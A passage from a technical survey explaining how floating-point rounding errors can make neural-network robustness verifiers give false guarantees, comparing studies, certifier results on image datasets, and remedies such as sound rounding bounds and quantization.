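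Rounding also affects verifiers for feed-forward networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested a verifier called MIPVerify on two small image classifiers, running each with five implementations of the same convolution. The images were darkened versions of test images, chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier would accept. In 82 of 320 combinations of image and implementation, the verifier guaranteed that small changes couldn't affect the label, but the running network gave a slightly changed image a different label. One fast implementation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

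Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds are correct for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they cover every output that the deployed network can produce. They tested eight verifiers on deceptive networks, and every verifier missed at least two of the four main attacks. One of the networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. The accuracy of another, which all the verifiers caught, changed just as drastically on one graphics processor depending on whether it handled one image at a time or ten.

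These networks were built to deceive, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined normally trained ones. He studied a certifier that calculates exactly but assumes that the network does too. For three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, he found false guarantees only for input changes of between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. At the usual sizes of change, an automated search found no false guarantees for ordinary test images. When he altered the weights to amplify rounding errors, the classifiers lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the same search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the guarantees. Rounding therefore matters most when an engineer has to verify a network from an untrusted source.

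### What sound arithmetic costs

According to Murray, most verifiers, including the VNN-COMP 2025 entrants α,β-CROWN, nnenum and NNV, assume real arithmetic. Shrinking the claim slightly, for example by verifying changes of up to 0.1 but promising safety only up to 0.09999, does not restore the guarantee. Jia and Rinard point out that rounding errors may be much larger than this margin in some networks.

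One remedy is to calculate how far rounding could move each output and require the network to be safe by more than that. Murray does this for fully connected ReLU classifiers. He compares his certifier with ERAN, the only other public tool he knows of that is sound for floating-point arithmetic and handles networks of this size. The table shows the percentage of test images that each tool certified and the network also classified correctly:

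| Images | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | ERAN, exact | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.4 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 36.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 75.4 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 71.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |

The figures overstate ERAN's performance, because they come from a modified version that undercounts its rounding errors. The two tools also check slightly different sets of changes, so the drop from exact to 32-bit arithmetic is more informative than the comparison between tools. Using 64-bit numbers caused no drop for either tool, but neither could certify anything with 16-bit numbers. This is a serious limitation, because much AI hardware uses 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Murray's guarantee also assumes standard rounding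 rules, which some specialised hardware doesn't follow.

Another remedy is to verify the program itself, including every rounding. This can reveal errors that don't appear in exact arithmetic. For example, the activation function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for a number just above 15. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), which gives this example, tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small programs. The largest contained a network with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. *TorchLean* (2026) instead defines 32-bit arithmetic inside a proof assistant, a program that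 checks mathematical proofs, and proves that its interval bounds enclose the exact values.

Any such model must match the order in which the deployed network adds its numbers. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier follows that order exactly. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the orders that give the most extreme results, a problem they suspect is NP-hard. Developers can fix the order by using software that always computes the same way, but *TAO* (2025) notes that this slows computation and takes engineering effort.

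Quantization can remove the cause of the problem. Jia and Rinard describe a network in which every activation is a multiple of some number s and every weight is a multiple of some number t. The correct result of a layer's multiplications and additions is then a multiple of st. If the arithmetic error is always less than half of st, rounding the computed result to the nearest multiple of st gives the correct value, whatever the order of the operations. Such a network behaves identically on every computer whose error stays below this limit, and a verifier can model it exactly. However, the developer has to train and deploy the quantized network, and Jia and Rinard warned that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for quantized networks than for ordinary ones.
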